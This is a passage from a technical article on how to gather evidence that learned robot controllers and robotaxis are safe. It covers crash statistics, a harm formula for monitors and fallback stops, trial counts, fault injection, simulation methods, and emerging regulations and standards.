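| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo's researchers excluded freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. They had published these methods in peer-reviewed papers.

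The gap between Waymo and human drivers is too large to be due to chance. The published figures imply that Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a small count, Waymo's true rate could be nearly three times as high, but it would still be about 85% below the human rate.

Robot arms have no comparable record. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is one of the more careful evaluations of learned robot controllers. It used blind, randomised trials, about 1,800 of them on real robots, which is enough to compare success rates. But even if all 1,800 had been harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 600 attempts, so an arm that makes 600 attempts a day could break something about once a day.

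### What a good record leaves open

Waymo relies on its safety case, rather than these figures, to show that its cars are safe enough. The safety case is a structured argument that Waymo completes before releasing a new configuration. The crash comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides little evidence about motorways, where a stopped car is in much more danger. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

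Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles.

The software also changes during those miles. Waymo's figures pool all its releases, and much of the good record may come from an old one. Suppose a new release is five times as likely as its predecessors to cause serious injury, and drives 30 million miles before it is replaced. If its predecessors matched Waymo's average rate so far, the new release would still have about a one in five chance of completing those miles without a serious crash. The fleet would still be safer than human drivers, but the record would not show that an update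 had made it worse.

The record leaves out delayed ambulances. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched a Waymo car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. For example, it would omit a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist.

Waymo's injury-crash totals include crashes in which someone runs into a stopped robotaxi, and the figures suggest that these may matter. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals don't distinguish between robotaxis hit from behind after stopping unexpectedly and those hit while waiting in an ordinary queue.

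In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) asked that companies report miles driven along with their crashes, and state for each crash whether the car had left its operational design domain (ODD), whether it had begun a fallback stop, and whether a remote worker was helping. These reports would let outsiders work out how many crashes follow a fallback stop.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a change sooner. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The researchers used recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test simple warning measures. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fleet operator could track such a measure after each update, but it could miss a car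 that stops in the wrong place while keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

The most basic limit of a record is that it comes after deployment. A company with a new robot has none and can't get one without exposing people to the machine, so it needs other evidence first.

### Adding up the harm

Such a company can estimate the total harm from evidence about the parts. Suppose that $n$ times an hour, the learned controller gets into a situation that may end in harm unless the fallback takes over. Suppose also that $a$ times an hour, the monitor triggers the fallback needlessly. What happens next depends on four probabilities:

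- $m$, the chance that a needed handover comes late or not at all
- $f$, the chance that the fallback fails although it took over in time
- $h$, the chance of harm after a late handover or a failed fallback
- $s$, the chance of harm in the end state, after the fallback has worked

Each timely use of the fallback then carries a risk of $r = fh + (1-f)s$, and the expected harm per hour is

$$H = n\,\big[\,mh + (1-m)\,r\,\big] + a\,r.$$

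For an invented machine with $n = 0.001$, $a = 0.01$, $m = 0.01$, $f = 0.001$, $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.0001$, the total is about 1.2 harmful events in 100,000 hours. It has five sources:

| Source of harm | Events per million hours |
|---|---|
| Needed handover comes late or not at all | 5.0 |
| Fallback fails after a needed handover | 0.5 |
| Harm in the end state after a needed handover | 0.1 |
| Fallback fails after a needless handover | 5.0 |
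| Harm in the end state after a needless handover | 1.0 |
| Total | 11.6 |

Without a fallback, this machine would cause 500 harmful events per million hours, so the fallback is well worth having. But needless handovers do slightly more harm in total than needed ones, because they happen ten times as often and each gives the fallback another chance to fail.

A more sensitive monitor could therefore make the machine more dangerous. If engineers halve the share of late handovers but triple the number of needless ones, the total rises from 1.2 to 2.1 events per 100,000 hours. They would do better to make the fallback more reliable first.

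The end state can matter even more. If a car stops in a live lane, $s$ might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The total then rises about tenfold, even with the same controller, monitor and stopping manoeuvre.

The formula gives a bruise the same weight as a death, so engineers should repeat the calculation for each level of severity. The formula also leaves out harm that no handover could prevent, such as someone tripping over a stationary robot.

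### How many trials it takes

If something fails with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $N$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5% at about $N = 3/p$. After $N$ trials without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/N$. For the invented machine, that means:

| What the developer wants to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
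|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 needed handovers come late | 300 situations that need a handover |
| The fallback fails less than once in 1,000 handovers | 3,000 handovers |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 end states lead to harm | 30,000 stops |
| The whole machine causes fewer than 1.2 harmful events in 100,000 hours | 260,000 hours |

A single robot working around the clock would take 30 years to accumulate the 260,000 hours. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would take a little over five months, and the count would restart if the developer retrained the controller during that time.

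These are minimum numbers. A fallback that fails on average once in 1,000 handovers has only a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-handover test. One that fails once in 5,000 has a 55% chance, so a fallback has to be considerably better than the target to pass reliably. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 handovers. A developer who relies on five estimates at once is more likely to be wrong about at least one. A simple remedy is to require 99% confidence for each, which raises the 3,000 handovers to about 4,600.

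Testing the parts seems to take much less time than testing the whole, but only if engineers can trigger handovers at will. The invented machine hands over 11 times in 1,000 hours, so waiting for 3,000 handovers to occur naturally would take about 270,000 hours, slightly longer than testing the whole machine.

### Listing what can go wrong

To provoke handovers, engineers need a list of things that can go wrong. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a way to build one. They study evasive manoeuvres, in which a car steers hard or even drifts because braking alone wouldn't prevent a crash. An earlier version of the method, in *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024), drew on the advice of stunt-driving experts.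 The method has four main steps:

1. Engineers list hazardous situations and grade the possible losses, separating those that people can put right from lasting ones such as injury.
2. For each command, they ask what happens if the system fails to give it, gives it when there is no danger, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late.
3. They draw the system as a few states, such as normal driving, hazard detected and manoeuvre under way, and mark which events lead from one state to another.
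4. Software generates tests that cover every hazard, unsafe command and change of state, over a range of speeds and road surfaces.

The questions in step 2 apply to any fallback. For a handover, the failures to check for are missed, unnecessary and late handovers, and a fallback that returns control too soon. The harm formula has no term for an early return, so engineers would have to add one for a machine that resumes by itself.

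Arab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated T-junction where a lorry blocks the road. In 1,880 simulations that varied speed, distance and road surface, evasive steering avoided the collision 81% of the time. The average impact speed was 9.0 kilometres per hour, compared with 18.9 for emergency braking alone. The tests covered every hazard and unsafe command on the list, whereas Arab and colleagues put the coverage of traditional methods at 1% or less.

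Full coverage of a list reveals nothing about hazards that are missing from it. The simulations also assumed that the car had correctly detected the lorry and the road, which is often the part most likely to fail. And covering a situation once isn't the same as measuring how often the car fails in it. To estimate a success rate to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, Arab and colleagues give a sufficient number of tests for each combination of conditions,

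$$n_c \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to 738 tests. At that rate, 1,880 simulations would cover just two combinations.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing the listed problems while the machine is running. Engineers might freeze a camera's picture, delay an action chunk, cut the air supply to a suction gripper or disconnect a car from its network. They record when the problem began, when the monitor reacted, whether the fallback could still work at that point, and what state the machine ended in. A single test gives evidence about $m$, $f$ and the end state together.

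The measured value of $m$ depends heavily on which faults are tested. Unplugging a camera is an easy test because the monitor only has to detect that no data are arriving. A frozen picture is harder to detect because it still looks valid, and a robot may continue to act on it for several seconds. A developer who tested only unplugged cameras would get an excellent value for $m$ that didn't apply to most real camera problems.

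Engineers also need to provoke the learned controller's own mistakes, since these determine the states in which the fallback takes over. They can save the states in which the controller hands over during supervised work and start tests from those states. On a real arm, someone has to recreate the state by hand before each test, for example by wedging an object back in a drawer. For dangerous cases, engineers can use substitutes, such as water for hot oil or a foam dummy for a pedestrian.

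The test results should then be weighted by how often each cause of handover occurs in real use. If a frozen camera accounts for 2% of real handovers and 30% of the tests, its weight in the final estimate should be 2%. These weights have to come from records of actual work, so a developer with a new machine can only guess them at first. A cautious developer would calculate the harm for several plausible sets of weights and rely on the worst result.

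### Simulating rare events

Simulation can supply many more trials, but running ordinary drives in a simulator wastes most of them. Suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place on ice, and the fallback fails on 1% of icy drives. In 10,000 simulated drives, only about 10 would be icy, and the fallback probably wouldn't fail on any of them.

Importance sampling, which Arab and colleagues include in their method, simulates the dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this afterwards. Each simulated drive gets the weight

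$$w = \frac{\text{how often these conditions occur in reality}}{\text{how often they occur in the simulation}}.$$

If engineers make half of the 10,000 drives icy, each icy drive gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Fifty of the 5,000 icy drives would end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate would be $50 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000 drives.

This answer is right only if dry roads are as safe as the engineers believe. Even with no crashes in 5,000 dry drives, the crash rate on dry roads could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling relies on engineers already knowing where the danger is, and it can make the system look safer than it is if they don't.

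Another technique, called splitting, divides a rare accident into stages. Suppose a car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian in 1% of simulated encounters, within 1 metre in 1% of those, and hits the pedestrian in 1% of those. The overall chance is one in a million. Engineers save the simulator's state whenever the car reaches a stage and start many new runs from there. A few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate, whereas simulating whole encounters would take millions of runs. The new runs need some randomness, such as in the pedestrian's next movement, or all runs from the same saved state would end the same way.

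Both techniques estimate the accident rate in the simulator. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Engineers therefore have to repeat a sample of the tests on a track or a real arm and compare the stopping distances, delays and failures with the simulated results. The behaviour of other drivers around a stopped car is harder to check this way than the stopping manoeuvre.

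### When the parts fail together

The harm formula uses one average for each part, which can be badly wrong when a single cause affects several parts. Dirt on a camera can confuse the learned controller and also blind the monitor that should notice the confusion. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of problems in tests with a clean camera but half of them when the camera is dirty. If dirty cameras cause one in ten of the needed handovers, the true value of $m$ is

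$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059,$$

almost six times the tested value.

Adding a second monitor helps less than it seems to if both monitors can fail for the same reason. If two monitors each miss 1% of problems and their misses are independent, both miss one problem in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog, both miss about one problem in 900. A developer who claims the one-in-10,000 rate has to show that the monitors fail for different reasons, for example because one measures force and the other uses a camera.

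Dependence also weakens the evidence from many machines. A thousand cars driving around the clock collect 260,000 hours in 11 days, but those days may include no storm, power cut or data outage. One cause can stop a whole fleet, as happened in the San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan outage. Each car then waits longer for help, so $s$ rises for all of them at once. Engineers should therefore calculate the harm separately for ordinary days and for such events, and weight the two results by how often they expect each.

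The numbers also affect one another. A more sensitive monitor lowers $m$ but raises $a$, and a controller that has learned to rely on its fallback raises $n$. A developer therefore can't combine the best value of each from different tests. All of them have to come from the same version of the controller, with the same monitor settings and fallback.

### UN Regulation No. 185

New UN rules for automated cars require a safety case. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel global regulation for countries that don't use the UN system of approvals. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month. But in a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls No. 185 a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries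 object within six months, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

A manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must keep reporting on its cars after deployment. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, says in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and these reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests under the draft global regulation.

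A safety case suits learned controllers because no fixed set of track tests could cover what they might do, but the quality of the argument depends on who checks it. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

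The regulation specifies when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition (its term for a minimal risk condition), but not how it should do so or where it should stop. Under the proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples of possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking space.

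In April 2026, SAE pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre. In another proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE wanted the guidance to make clear that cars leaving their ODD must aim to stop somewhere safe. In July, the drafters removed the passage on stopping places from the reporting guidance and agreed to look later at stops whose location may have contributed to a collision. Until they do, a regulator could have complete reports from a company and still lack a measure of $s$.

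GlobalAutoRegs lists papers from September 2026 in which Britain raised open questions about mitigated risk conditions and identified requirements that have no matching assessment. In October, Japan proposed a plan for dealing with end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to trace after an accident. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through a company's management processes, partly so that authorities wouldn't have to approve each updated model again. That would spare developers a lot of work, but the processes would have to include new handover tests whenever an update changes where or how often a car hands over.

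### Standards for learned components

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It lists topics the safety case has to address, and it calls for independent assessment and for companies to track indicators that show whether their claims still hold in use. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. A company could include the harm formula in its safety case, with one indicator for each of the six quantities.

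ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it define what a learned component must do, manage the data for training and testing it, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The specification is most useful for learned perception, which a fallback may need in order to find the shoulder. Since ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres does not cover the decision to begin one, a developer has to combine several standards for a single handover.

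For robot arms in Europe, the new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", and it forbids such machines from acting beyond their defined task and space. That assessment rule doesn't cover an ordinary laser scanner that stops an arm, even if a learned controller moves the arm. It might cover a learned monitor that has to protect people, although the wording is open to dispute for a model that no longer changes after sale. This gives developers another reason to protect people with physical sensors and use learned monitors only to supervise the task.

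None of these documents sets a limit on how often a learned controller may hand over too late, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

### A checklist for an arm in a work cell

The following claims concern an arm that has a learned controller, a protective stop and a scripted retreat, and that handles varied objects behind a scanner. The numbers are for the invented machine described above, and would have to be much stricter for a harm as serious as a lost finger.

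| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm stops before a person can reach it | Stopping times and distances measured as ISO 10218:2025 requires, at the highest speed, longest reach and heaviest load that the safety system permits |
| The learned controller can't get round the safety system | A review of every path to the motors, and tests in which the controller sends extreme commands, freezes or crashes |
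| The monitor catches dangerous mistakes in time | For each listed harm, 300 provoked mistakes on new tasks, all with a handover before the last moment at which the retreat works |
| The retreat works from where the controller leaves the arm | 3,000 handovers without a failure, starting from saved handover states, with jammed, fragile and overhanging objects in realistic proportions |
| The arm is harmless once it has stopped | Tests of each stop with every permitted tool and load, including a loss of power and of air pressure |
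| Needless handovers don't cancel the benefit | A count over normal shifts, entered in the harm formula |
| The arm can safely resume | Restarts after each kind of stop, with old commands deleted and a limit on retries |
| The claims survive retraining | The handover tests repeated from the new controller's own handover states |

If the developer can't collect 300 realistic examples of a mistake, it is safer to remove the hazard, for example by keeping knives out of the robot's cell.

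### A checklist for a robotaxi

A robotaxi needs evidence about the road and the fleet as well as the car.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car notices a fault while it can still stop safely | Injected faults in sensors, computers, brakes and data links, including frozen and dirty cameras, with the delay measured each time |
| Each type of stop works | Track tests on bends, on wet roads and with traffic behind, and simulations that agree with them |
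| The car chooses the right stop after a crash | Staged collisions with dummies, including one trapped under the car |
| Every likely stopping place is acceptable | A map of where the car would end up from each point on its routes, with the expected wait for help, and a ban on stretches where the risk is too high |
| The fleet can cope with a shared failure | Drills that cut the data link or darken the traffic lights for many cars at once, recording where they stop and how long the road stays blocked |
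| Emergency workers can move a stopped car | Timed exercises with fire and ambulance crews, including one without a data connection |
| The whole service does less harm than human drivers | Crashes per million miles for each road type and major software release, together with the number, place and length of stops and any delay to emergency vehicles |
| The claims survive an update | The fault and handover tests repeated before release, and near misses compared with the previous version afterwards |
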